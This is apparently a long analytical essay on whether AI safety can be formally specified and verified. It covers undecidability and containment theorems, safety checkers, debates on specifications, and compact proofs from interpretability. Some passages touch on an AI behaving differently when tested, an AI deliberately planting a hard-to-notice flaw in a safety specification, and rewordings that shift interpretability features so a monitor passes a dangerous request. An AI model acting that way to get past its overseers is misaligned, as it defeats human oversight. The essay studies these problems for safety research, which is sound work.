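The theorem covers a program's behaviour but not its code. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that it is easy to decide whether a program's description has at most 100 states. It is also easy to check a rule that a program must not contain the instruction for erasing the disk. If there is no other way to erase the disk, any program that follows this rule is safe. The rule is stricter than necessary, because it also rejects programs that contain the instruction but never run it.

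### Superintelligence and alignment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to a machine far more intelligent than any person. The paper assumes that the machine can run any program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one operation that harms humans. Containment, as the paper defines it, requires a control strategy that stops the machine when it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. The strategy would therefore have to predict whether any given program harms humans. This is as hard as the halting problem, because for any program P there is another program that simulates P and then harms humans, and it reaches the harmful step only if P halts.

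*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca and colleagues, proves less than its title suggests. The theorem shows that no filter can block all the harmful programs and none of the others. A computer with no connection to the outside world is still contained, whatever it runs. The proof depends on this, since it assumes that the simulated program can't hurt anyone. Alfonseca and colleagues recognise that complete isolation would work but would give up the benefits of the machine. The 2016 preprint, which has the same title, described containment as impossible in principle. The published version changes this to "total containment" and adds that in practice people would have to accept an error rate that could be arbitrarily small but not zero.

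*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies Rice's theorem to whether an AI model does what its designers intend. It assumes we already have a judge function J(i, o), which returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. Even then, no verifier can determine, for every model, whether J would accept all its outputs. Given any verifier, one can build a model that runs the verifier on its own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model produces an unacceptable output, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it produces only acceptable ones.

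Melo and colleagues conclude from this that designers should build models that always halt. An ordinary neural network has a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes. If its input is also limited to L bits, one can in principle run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and apply J to each output, which makes the question decidable. But an input of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters) already allows around 10³⁰¹ possibilities, too many to test. It takes less computation to run J on each output as the model produces it and replace any unacceptable output with a harmless default.

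An AI agent calls a model repeatedly, and the loop may never end even if each call does. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps. J would also have to evaluate the agent's whole course of action, not just single outputs.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite machine is not enough, because a system that rewrites itself may turn into any of infinitely many others. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can determine in general whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes, but some systems that keep changing can be proved safe too. For example, a program that prints 1 today and rewrites itself each day to print the next number never stops changing, but we can prove that it will never erase the disk. Undecidability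 rules out a method that works for all self-modifying systems, but designers could still build a system that installs a change only with a proof that the new version is safe.

### Particular programs

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that although no procedure can check every program, engineers only need to check the ones they want to run, and they can choose to write programs that are easy to reason about. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

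Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses, but argues that safety research should concentrate on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. It makes sense to plan for the worst circumstances a system might meet, but the impossibility theorems are about the worst program anyone could write. Designers have some choice about which program they build, so the theorems do not show that safety proofs are impossible.

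Designers have less choice with learned systems, because training selects the weights, and nothing guarantees that the resulting network will have a safety proof short enough to find. But checking networks is NP-complete, so it is decidable, though it can require a great deal of computation.

The researchers at CSER also replied to the assumption that a superintelligence can run any program, suggesting that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. That was reasonable in 2021, but AI agents now write and run new programs all the time, and much of their usefulness depends on it. A better reply is that nobody has to predict what a program will do if it has no access to the means of doing harm. If a sandbox provably gives programs no access to the disk, no program inside it can erase the disk, including the one that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture.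 This works only for acts that an agent never needs to perform.

Some writers still use the theorem as evidence against a technical solution. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites Alfonseca and colleagues to argue that monitoring cannot reliably detect harm. Großmann acknowledges that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, and describes the hardness results for verification as worst-case. The broader argument therefore depends on whether useful general systems can meet such restrictions, which computability theory does not settle.

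### The cost of answering "unknown"

The proofs above assume that the checker must answer "yes" or "no" every time. A checker that may also answer "unknown" can be right whenever it gives a definite answer. The search for busy beavers, which are very small programs that do as much as possible before stopping, used such checkers. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues noted that about 40 programs with five states remained unsettled. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes checkers that answer "halt", "non-halt" or "unknown", each specialised in one kind of endless behaviour. The collaboration behind the paper had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 five-state programs halts, and it finished in July 2024 with a proof in Coq, although the halting problem for programs of every size remains undecidable.

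For safety, the natural rule is to run a program only if the checker proves it safe. The Linux kernel's checker for small extension programs, which Pérez-Acle mentions, works this way. This rule blocks some safe programs, and one can construct an example for any checker that never approves an unsafe program. The example is a program that searches for evidence the checker would accept as proof of the program's own safety, and erases the disk if it finds any. The checker never approves this program, because approval would make it unsafe. The search therefore never succeeds and the program never erases anything, so it is a safe program that the checker fails to approve. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers. Each program was about 940 characters longer than the checker it defeated.

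A time limit makes the question decidable. Running a program for T steps in a sandbox shows whether it erases the disk in that time. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this in the worst case. A program could run the checker on its own code, erase the disk if the verdict is "safe", and otherwise do nothing. If the checker finishes well before the limit, its verdict on this program is wrong. A checker can be much faster than a full run on every program only if it sometimes answers "unknown" or makes mistakes.

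Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each one for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but running each for 128 steps missed none. A separate test covered all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language. The methods tested gave an answer only when they had proof, and they settled 98.2% of the safety questions without error.

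Random programs are a poor guide to what a capable AI system might write, particularly one that is trying to get past the checker. But a checker that approves only what it can prove safe will reject a hostile program, however clever. An honest author can get programs approved by writing in a style the checker can follow, or by attaching a proof. How much people lose by using such a checker depends on whether useful programs can be written in that style, and the theorems do not show that they can't.

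### Undecidable but precisely specified

These theorems limit which properties can be checked, not which can be specified exactly. Program P halts on input x if there is some number t such that P stops after t steps. A program "never erases the disk" if, for every number t, it has not erased the disk by step t. Both definitions settle every case, but no program can decide either property for all programs. Pérez-Acle notes that such rules have short, exact descriptions in ordinary arithmetic but lack a checking procedure.

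Undecidability doesn't imply that a safety specification is impossible to write. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that people have already expressed "a perfectly reliable set of control strategies" in a programming language. Melo and colleagues assume that the judge function exists, and say that defining it is the main practical difficulty of their filter. With a hypothetical device that solved the halting problem, we could find out whether an agent will ever delete a certain folder, but we still wouldn't know whether the user wanted it deleted.

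The theorems do not rule out the code Shah asked for either, because he allowed it to reject some safe systems. A program that rejects every system never passes an unsafe one, so the hard part is accepting enough useful systems and defining "safe" correctly.

Computability theory offers some guidance on how to word a specification. If a program breaks the rule "never erase the disk", watching it will eventually reveal this, but watching can never prove that it will always comply. For "eventually answer every request", watching can prove neither compliance nor violation, because the next request may go unanswered and a late answer may still come. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that a program meets by doing something visible, such as "ask for approval before the first write". Once the program has asked, nothing it does later can undo that. However, people would probably want "ask for approval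 before every write", which is again a rule about what the program must never do.

### Safety as never making a false claim

Some impossibility results begin with a definition of safety. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) under their definitions. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

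Let A be a system that examines programs and may declare that a program always stops. Assume for simplicity that A always finishes and gives the same answer each time. (Panigrahy and Sharan also prove the result without these assumptions.) Let D be a program that runs A on D's own code. D loops forever if A declares that D always stops, and otherwise stops at once.

If A answered "always stops", D would loop forever and the answer would be false. A safe A therefore never gives this answer, so D always stops. Anyone who accepts that A is safe has now proved that D always stops, which A can never state. A human can solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI. Trust matters because the human's proof assumes that A is safe.

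The proof is correct, but the failure has little to do with intelligence. Suppose someone asks Bob, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Bob cannot truthfully answer "yes" or "no". A bystander who trusts Bob never to say anything false can work out that Bob will stay silent, so the correct answer is "no". The bystander doesn't have to be cleverer than Bob to do this, because the question isn't about the bystander's own answer. Similarly, a different AI system could answer correctly about D. Retraining A to answer correctly about D would not remove the limitation, because someone could write a new program that refers to the retrained system. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior. But under their definition, an AI system that could prove every theorem humans have proved would still not be an AGI if it failed on the question about D.

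A version of the result also holds for systems that give probabilities. To be safe, any probability such a system gives that a program halts must be within 0.25 of the true probability. For any safe system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but the system gives no answer about it.

"Never makes a false claim" is a precise definition, but it is not what most people mean by safety. A system could erase every disk it can reach and still meet it. The landlord's agent that mentions the fresh paint to a tenant worried about damp also meets it. A system that wrongly predicts that a harmless program will halt violates the definition without hurting anyone. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that practical uses may rely on other definitions. Their theorem matters for a system that verifies programs, since it shows that such a system must sometimes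 abstain. For most purposes, a system that avoids harm and occasionally answers "don't know" would be safe enough.

### An argument from information theory

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) claims to prove that nobody can completely specify harm. The argument uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Let O be the true answer to whether a randomly chosen case is harmful. If half of all cases are harmful, the entropy H(O) is 1 bit. Let I be what the specification provides about that case, such as its verdict. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much knowing I reduces the uncertainty about O. If I is a verdict that is always right, the mutual information is also 1 bit. If the verdict is right 90% of the time for both harmful and harmless cases, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

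Young's theorem is that if harm (O) is "external" to the specification (I), then I(O; I) is always less than H(O). In the proof sketch, O contains information that is not in I, because O is external. A perfect specification would require I(O; I) = H(O), so I would have to fully determine O. That contradicts the first step, so no specification is perfect.

The first step already contains the conclusion. By definition,

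H(O) − I(O; I) = H(O | I),

where H(O | I) is the uncertainty about harm that remains once the verdict is known. To say that O contains information missing from I is to say that H(O | I) is greater than zero, which is the theorem in different notation. The proof gives no reason to believe it other than that harm is external.

If "external" only means that the truth doesn't depend on what the specification says, the first step is false. Whether a list is in order doesn't depend on what anyone writes down, but the three rules in the Rocq textbook determine it in every case. Similarly, if someone tosses a coin and writes down the result, the coin is external to the paper, but the paper contains all the information about how it landed.

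Young also proposes I(O; I) divided by H(O) as a measure of how well aligned a system is, where higher is better. A specification that labels every harmful case harmless and every harmless case harmful would get the highest possible score of 1, because reversing its verdicts gives the correct labels.

The paper's discussion of ambiguity is more persuasive. Young defines the semantic entropy of a concept as the uncertainty about which meaning people give it. If half of people count emotional distress as harm and half do not, that disagreement adds 1 bit to the semantic entropy of "harm". Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment when semantic entropy is above zero. To support this, Young infers from H(O) > 0 that I(O; I) must be less than H(O), but the coin toss is a counterexample to that inference too.

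Ambiguity is still an obstacle. In one of Young's examples, a hospital can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with a severe injury, and people disagree about which choice does less harm. A specification can settle this by choosing one meaning of "harm", just as a programmer has to choose one meaning of "remove duplicates". People who prefer another meaning will then think the specification is wrong. But this disagreement about what the truth is, or whether there is one, does not limit how much of the truth a formula can contain.

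A counting argument gives a valid result that is closer to what Young wanted. If ten yes-or-no facts describe each case, there are 1,024 possible cases and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to divide them into harmful and harmless. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one in 16 million of these divisions has such a description. Most conceivable notions of harm are therefore too irregular to describe much more briefly than with a complete table. But people's notion of harm is not a random choice from all the conceivable ones. They learn it from limited examples and apply it to new cases with a fair amount of agreement, which suggests that it has a good deal of structure. To prove that no usable specification of harm exists, someone would have to show that this structure is still too complicated to write down, which depends on facts about people that none of these theorems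 contain.

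## The argument that a specification requires understanding intelligence

Another argument allows that a correct safety specification may exist, but denies that writing it would save anyone work:

1. Whether a general AI system is safe depends on its aims, its reasoning and its effects in open surroundings.
2. To describe these exactly for a learned system, people need a correct formal theory of them.
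3. That theory is most of what people need to build a system that is safe by construction.

If all three premises are true, a specification does not make a safe system easier to build. Anyone who could write it would already understand intelligence well enough to design the system directly, without training an opaque network and then trying to verify it.

The argument's conclusion has two versions. The strong version is that anyone who can specify a safe system can also design one, and the weak version is that specifying is no easier than designing. Suppose researchers would need 30 years to write the specification and engineers another 10 to build a system that meets it, while a different group could design a safe system directly in 25. The strong version would then be false, because building the system would still take ten years after the specification was finished. The weak version would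 be true, which is enough to show that the specification saves no time. The specification could still be worth having, because the group that finished in 25 years might be unable to prove that its system is safe.

### The exchange of August 2019

In August 2019, Rohin Shah asked on an online forum about a belief he thought was common, that people need something close to a proof before they build powerful AI. He distinguished the moral claim that going ahead without one would be irresponsible from the prediction that doing so would almost certainly end in catastrophe. He was unsure about the moral claim and rejected the prediction.

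John Wentworth accepted something like the prediction. He expected that once people had solved the conceptual problems, proofs would be fairly easy, meaning that a team of experts could reliably produce one in a year or two. His example was sorting. People prove a sorting program correct by using an insight into what "sorted" means, rather than by going through every possible output. The insight is that a fairly small set of comparisons between pairs is enough to show that a list is sorted. A list of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, but only the 999 pairs of neighbours need to be compared. Wentworth argued that the insights behind a proof are often the same ones that people need to design the algorithm.

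*Deriving insertion sort by proof* (2017) takes this further by treating the algorithm and the proof as one object. The steps of insertion sort also prove that every list has a sorted version, and anyone who follows that proof on a particular list is running the algorithm.

A proof with less insight gives a worse program. For example, one could prove that any list can be sorted by noting that it has finitely many arrangements, one of which must be in order. The matching program tries the arrangements one by one, and a list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. This proof starts from the same definition of "sorted" as the more insightful one. Wentworth's observation therefore links the algorithm to the proof, but the argument about safety needs a link between the algorithm and the specification.

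For AI, Wentworth concluded that the conceptual work has to come first, because people still lacked basic insights into what "aligned" means. He thought that with those insights, people could write an AI that always passes a check for deception, just as programmers write sorting programs that always pass a check for order. He gave the proofs themselves a minor role. Their absence worried him because it would show that people did not understand the system well enough to predict whether it was safe.

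Shah thought the gap between testing and proving was much larger. An observer can tell whether Bob is manipulating Alice by watching them, but can't prove that Bob will never manipulate anyone. Shah also doubted that words such as "deception", "aligned" and "want" have clean formal definitions that would allow a perfect check. Testers can work with extreme cases, which people identify reliably, but a proof must also cover the unclear cases in between. He concluded that safety would have to rely heavily on testing, and cited the wind tunnels and crash tests that other engineers use.

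Wentworth answered that he knew of no branch of engineering that relies mainly on tests. Engineers start from principles they understand, and testing catches simple mistakes, such as mixed-up units, or a phenomenon they forgot to consider. They also make a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but Wentworth said nobody knows which number to double for AI.

He is right about beams, but medicine is closer to Shah's picture. Surgeons used general anaesthetics for more than a century without an agreed explanation of how they work, relying on experience and trials. However, a capable AI system, unlike an anaesthetic, may behave differently when it can tell that people are testing it.

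Another participant in the discussion worried that very capable systems might fail in ways that weaker ones never do. Shah expected smaller failures with the same cause to come first, so people would notice the cause and fix it. In an interview that week, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from people concerned with the long-term future. He called the figure extremely rough. Someone could agree with Shah about definitions and still find the remaining risk too high to leave to testing.

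### Wei Dai's comparison

Wei Dai raised a different doubt, having found no serious proposal to formalise the statement "running this AI system will be beneficial". The closest thing Dai could find to Shah's prediction was a 2012 remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky about a much narrower property, that an AI remains stable when it modifies itself.

Dai argued that formalising "beneficial" would be informal work that is easy to get wrong. People could trust the result only after many competent researchers had looked for flaws and found none. But those researchers could instead examine the AI's design and prove or test narrower properties such as stability. With enough effort, that might give about as much confidence.

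This is an argument for the weak conclusion, though Dai did not think it was decisive. A formal statement of "beneficial" would be far smaller than the design of an AI, so there would be less to examine. But a proof might take a great deal of research, and requiring one might restrict the design so much that the AI could not compete. Dai thought it was too early to say which approach was better. Proofs have become much easier to produce since 2019, which weakens the point about research effort, but the restriction on the design and the difficulty of trusting the formal statement remain.

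A participant in the online discussion *a brief case for theorems* similarly says that in mathematics generally, stating a theorem, or setting up the steps towards it, can sometimes be most of the work, and that this part depends on human judgement and ordinary language. Fermat's Last Theorem is an exception, since it can be stated in one line but took centuries to prove.

### Whether intelligence is more like momentum or fitness

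Shah and Wentworth agreed that their underlying disagreement was about how exact a theory of intelligence can be. *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on this dispute, traces the name "realism about rationality" to Richard Ngo, who used it in 2018 for the view that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity for any object, but fitness has no such formula because it depends on the whole organism and its environment. For example, thick fur helps an animal in the Arctic but may kill it in a desert.

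If intelligence is like momentum, people might discover the theory that the argument requires, and they might well learn from it how to build a safe system. If intelligence is like fitness, the theory may not exist in any usable form, and people would have to make AI safe without it, if they could at all.

The wiki page breaks Shah's own scepticism into three claims: that imprecise theories are a poor basis for building things several levels above them, that real AI systems are several levels above any mathematical theory of rational agents, and that such theories will always be imprecise.

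Computers show how much precision matters. If a logic gate gave a wrong result once in a million operations, a program that needed a billion gate operations would have about 1,000 errors. Real gates fail so rarely that programmers can write software without thinking about electronics. A theory of behaviour that is right 80% of the time is useful for a single prediction, but its errors build up over a chain of predictions.

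Another difficulty, according to the wiki page, is that even a precise theory of agents may be of little help in understanding AI systems that people built without using it. Abram Demski, who works on such theories, hopes that knowing how to build agents from the ground up would help people predict, at least roughly, what a trained system will do.

The history of steam engines gives this hope some support. Engineers had been building them for about a century when Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of their efficiency in 1824, and the theory applied to existing engines as well as new ones. An engine that takes in heat at 100°C and gives it off at 20°C can turn at most about 21% of the heat into work, whatever its design. But engineers can't work out how to build a good engine from this limit alone. A theory of intelligence could similarly set exact limits on what any system can do while giving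 little guidance on how to build one. Such a theory would help with specifications, but the strong conclusion would still be false.

### Restricting effects instead of aims

An obvious reply to the first premise is that a specification could restrict only the system's effects and leave out its aims and reasoning, as the specification for the water tank did. Laws often work this way. A speed limit applies to all drivers whatever their reasons for speeding, and a camera can enforce it without any theory of those reasons. One proposal for AI is to look for a formal property that rules out the worst outcomes and preserves a minimum of good ones, such as everyone having the resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living. Its supporters compare this to how societies have gradually defined exactly which acts they forbid.

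Unlike speeding, fraud depends on what a person intended, and legislators have not found a way to define it by its effects alone. A person who sells a worthless painting may have meant to deceive the buyer or may have made an honest mistake.

Koen Holtman, who designed the safety layer for utility-maximising agents, recommends that researchers state one useful safety property at a time and look for a mechanism that has it whatever learning algorithm the agent uses. He thinks it would be pointless to try to specify all human goals at once. Such a property does not require a theory of how the network reasons, so his approach avoids much of the need to understand intelligence.

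The difficulty returns when the system affects the world mainly through what it tells people, because the specification then needs a model of how they respond. Engineers would need a theory of human minds instead of the AI's mind, and human intelligence is not obviously easier to describe.

Aims also matter because every list of bad effects is incomplete. Suppose engineers forbid an AI gardener to poison pets but forget about bees. A gardener that cares about the neighbourhood might still avoid a pesticide that kills bees, while one that only obeys the list would have no reason to. The first premise fails for a narrow system in a well-understood setting, where a list can be good enough, but it is much more plausible for a general system.

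### Pointing to a judgement instead of defining it

People can often refer to something they cannot define, as when they train a network on labelled photographs. A specification might refer to human judgement in the same way, by treating an action as acceptable if a certain group of people would approve of it after a year of careful thought. Writing such a specification would not require a theory of what makes actions acceptable.

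A specification based on people's preferences requires an exact way to pick out those people. "The person who uses this terminal" is short and clear, but an AI that took over the terminal would fit the description itself. A more exotic idea is to scan a particular person's brain and simulate it, which would copy the person's preferences without anyone having to describe them. The definition would be exact, since the scan is data, but it would depend on technology that seems to be decades behind AI and on enough neuroscience to make the simulation work.

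An easier way to specify safety is to use a language model that answers questions in ordinary language. The model's weights are fixed, and so is the method of choosing each answer. Someone describes an action to the model and asks whether the action would harm the user, and the action counts as "acceptable" if the model answers "no". This is a fully formal specification, because the weights and the code that runs them determine the answer in every case, and nobody has to understand how the model reaches it. So the second premise would be false if it meant that people need a theory to write *any* formal specification of safety.

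The premise is right that people also need the specification to be correct. Shah's complaint about passing the buck applies here, since the difficult part is now inside the model. People can gather evidence by comparing the model's verdicts with their own on randomly chosen cases. As with harmful answers, sampling gives a statistical limit on the error rate without requiring a theory of harm.

A capable system chooses the plan that scores highest on its task. Suppose it considers a million plans, and the specification wrongly accepts 1,000 harmful ones, or 0.1% of the total. If any of these score higher than every harmless plan, the system will choose one of them. A specification that is good enough for checking an ordinary assistant's suggestions could therefore fail to stop a powerful search from selecting a harmful plan.

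The meaning of the words can also drift. If developers train a model by rewarding it for certain answers, "harm" may come to mean whatever earns the reward. Keeping a frozen copy of the judge would prevent this, but the copy would apply its old concepts to new situations.

People can write a specification without a formal theory, but they can't rely on testing to show that it will hold up under intense optimisation. A theory might show this. For systems of limited ability, more thorough testing, including deliberate attempts to fool the judge, might also be enough, though it is hard to know how limited they must be.

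### From a definition to a working system

The third premise is that someone with the theory would have most of what they need to build the system. In chess, a player is in checkmate if their king is under attack and no legal move can end the attack. A beginner can learn this in minutes and still not know how to checkmate a good opponent. Similarly, checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 is easier than finding the two factors of 8,051. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the difference in difficulty is so great that widely used codes rely on it.

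These examples disprove the general principle that whoever can specify something can design it. They do not quite disprove the premise, because a supporter of the argument can reply that the definition of checkmate contains no theory of good play, while a safety specification would have to contain a theory of aims and reasoning. The reply is fair, but the premise still needs more support than the example of sorting. A definition of safety might suggest a method, as the definition of sorting does, or it might only give a way to check an answer, as in factoring.

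One tradition in computer science supports the comparison with sorting. Its slogan, from Edsger Dijkstra, is to develop the program and its proof hand in hand. Programmers start from the specification, and they can often tell from the next line of the proof which code to write. Holtman learned this method in the 1990s and thinks it suits AI safety well. A critic replied that it still needs a specification to start from, and that specifying alignment would be about as hard as proving P ≠ NP. If anything, that understates the difficulty, because P ≠ NP has an exact statement, which lets a machine check any proposed proof, and nobody has such a statement for alignment.

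With unlimited computing power, the strong conclusion becomes trivially true. Suppose a specification covers both safety and usefulness, and a computer can check any program against it in a finite time. Searching all programs in order of length would then find one that meets the specification, if any exists. Exhaustive search is practical for noughts and crosses, because players can fill the nine squares in only 362,880 orders. It is infeasible for chess, which has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, and for programs, since there are about 10¹⁵⁰ that are just 500 bits long.

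The search also requires no understanding of intelligence, so it hardly supports the idea that specifying and designing depend on the same theory. It makes a correct specification more important, because if the definition of sorting is faulty, the search might well stop at the program that returns an empty list.

In practice, developers train models instead of searching exhaustively. The first stage of training a language model has a simple objective, which is to give a high probability to the token that comes next in a text. If the model gave that token a probability p, the loss is −log p, which falls from about 1.39 to 0.69 as p rises from 25% to 50%. The formula contains no theory of reasoning. Yet models trained first on this objective, and then on human ratings and tasks with checkable answers, have proved long-open conjectures.

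Developers therefore built capable systems without understanding intelligence. They also built systems that hold helpful conversations before anyone could define what makes a conversation helpful. So capability was easier to design than to specify, which fits the weak conclusion but not the strong one.

It is less clear whether the same holds for safety. If training on examples can produce safe systems, people can have safe AI without a specification, although they won't be able to prove it is safe. If it can't, a correct specification would be very useful, because developers could train against it and reject every system that fails, without knowing how the successful ones work. A specification would then be a shortcut, provided someone could write it without first developing the theory needed for a direct design.

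### Specifications written by AI

AI systems might do the conceptual work themselves. A system that wrote a correct safety specification might understand intelligence very well, and the third premise might be true of it. People would still have to decide whether to accept the specification, and they might understand intelligence no better than before.

*Asking the Right Question* proposes that people check the statement and leave the proof to the machine, but it accepts that shallow reading and unjustified confidence remain dangerous. For a theorem about numbers, the statement and its definitions may fill a page of familiar terms. A definition of deception for a general AI system could be far longer and depend on concepts that the AI invented. Suppose it contains a mistake that matters in one situation in 10,000. Reviewers who judge 1,000 randomly chosen situations have only about a 10% chance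 of seeing one that reveals it. If the AI that wrote the definition included the mistake deliberately, it could choose one that reviewers were even less likely to notice.

A second AI system could search for cases in which the definition gives a bad result. People would then only have to judge those cases, which is much easier than understanding the whole definition. The landlord's true but misleading remark about fresh paint is one such case, because a reader can see at once that a definition limited to false statements wrongly leaves it out. This method works well when people recognise a bad result on sight, but less well when a case takes expert knowledge to assess or people disagree about it. It also can't show that no bad cases remain.

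Better AI therefore makes it easier to write specifications and find their faults, which weakens the claim that people must have a full theory before anyone can write a specification. But human judgement is still needed unless people trust the AI's judgement about safety, and the specification was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

### What understanding does for a proof

Researchers can measure Wentworth's link between insight and proof, at least in very small networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The specification takes one line and can be written without understanding a network. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible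 inputs.

Each network has one attention layer, which gives every number in the input a weight. Gross and colleagues examined the networks' inner workings and found that the weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number goes up by one, and that the layer then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. For the input 5, 12, 40, 41, the 41 gets roughly 77% of the weight and the 40 gets nearly all the rest, so the network answers 41.

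They then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each is a calculation on a network's weights that returns a percentage, together with a proof that the network's accuracy is at least that high. They measured the proof's length by the amount of arithmetic in the calculation.

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
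| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how the attention layer works | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one technique for combining bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

Running the network on every input requires no understanding of how it works, but the computation grows with the fifth power of the number of possible values. Doubling the range from 64 numbers to 128 would multiply the computation by 32. The next strategy relies on attention taking a weighted average. Because of this, if the network is right about certain simplified versions of an input, each with at most three different numbers, it is also right about the input itself. The computation then grows only with the cube of the number of values.

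The shortest proofs rely on the explanation of how the network finds the largest number. They lose accuracy because they bound parts of the network separately. Suppose a setting y can be 0 or 1, one part contributes 10 when y = 0 and nothing when y = 1, and another part does the opposite. The total is always 10, but the lowest value of each part is 0, so bounding them separately only proves that the total is at least 0. Knowing that both parts depend on y makes it possible to regroup the terms and recover the 10. The technique missing from the last row of the table does this kind of regrouping, and it doubles the accuracy the proof guarantees with about the same amount of computation.

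Explanations that fit a network better gave better guarantees. One short proof treats the attention weight as if it depended only on the size of each number, which is approximately true. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that this description fit more closely.

These results support Wentworth's view that proofs and insights go together. They also show that a specification can be separate from both. The requirement to return the largest number stayed the same in every proof, and only the understanding of the network changed. The networks were trained before anyone knew how they worked.

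The guarantees are too weak for a safety proof. A system that must never take a certain action needs a guarantee about every input, but an accuracy of 95.3% allows almost 800,000 wrong answers, and the proof does not show which inputs produce them.

Gross and colleagues also found a problem that may become worse in larger networks. Every explanation leaves out some small, apparently random details, and a proof has to cover the case where these combine in the most harmful way possible. In one attempt, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in real networks. If so, a reliable network might have no compact proof of its reliability.

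*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, because a good explanation should give a strong guarantee from a short calculation. In AXRP's *40* (2025), a podcast interview with Gross, host Daniel Filan asked whether the purpose was to measure understanding or to obtain more proofs about networks, and said Gross's summary sounded more like the first. The method is already informative as a measure of understanding, but it has made less progress toward guarantees about large models.

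### Proofs for larger networks

Later work has extended the link between understanding and proof, but not yet to whole language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues studied networks trained on the mathematics of groups and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. In both that work and the original study, people had to write a new proof by hand for each kind of network and task.

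The 2026 paper describes a standard way to produce such proofs with a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity at many layers through one shared list of features. The proof goes through the network layer by layer. If the description is off by at most ε after one layer, and the next layer can magnify differences by a factor of up to K, the error after the next layer is at most K × ε plus any new error that layer adds. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.01, the limit after ten layers is about 10, or a thousand times the error from a single layer, even if most of the errors cancel out in practice.

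The crosscoder proofs gave meaningful bounds for single layers of a small story-writing model with 33 million parameters, but not for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the proof follows only the largest one. In an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature accounted for 30% of the total effect on a typical neuron. A penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. Researchers can apparently train for descriptions that are easier to use in proofs.

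*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates the related task of finding a small part of a network that provably behaves like the whole network throughout a range of inputs. In experiments on image models, the parts it found came with much stronger guarantees than parts found by standard methods.

Ladner and Althoff show that the usual descriptions of language models can be unreliable. Researchers often train a second, more readable network to imitate part of a model and interpret that network's features. In one example, a request about growing a dangerous microbe activates features for the biological sense of "culture". After a slight rewording, the main features concern workplace culture, so a reviewer who relied on them would let the request through.

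Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to prove a limit on how far the readable network can depart from the original when someone replaces words with synonyms. The differences were substantial and grew in later layers. Retraining the readable network with the verifier's help reduced the proven limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even so, of the 20 most active features for a sentence, only two or three provably stayed in the top 20 under every substitution considered. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to the language model itself, whose predictions also change with small rewordings. If a specification forbade the model to act while a feature labelled "deception" was among its most active, whether the model broke the rule could depend on which of two synonyms the user typed.
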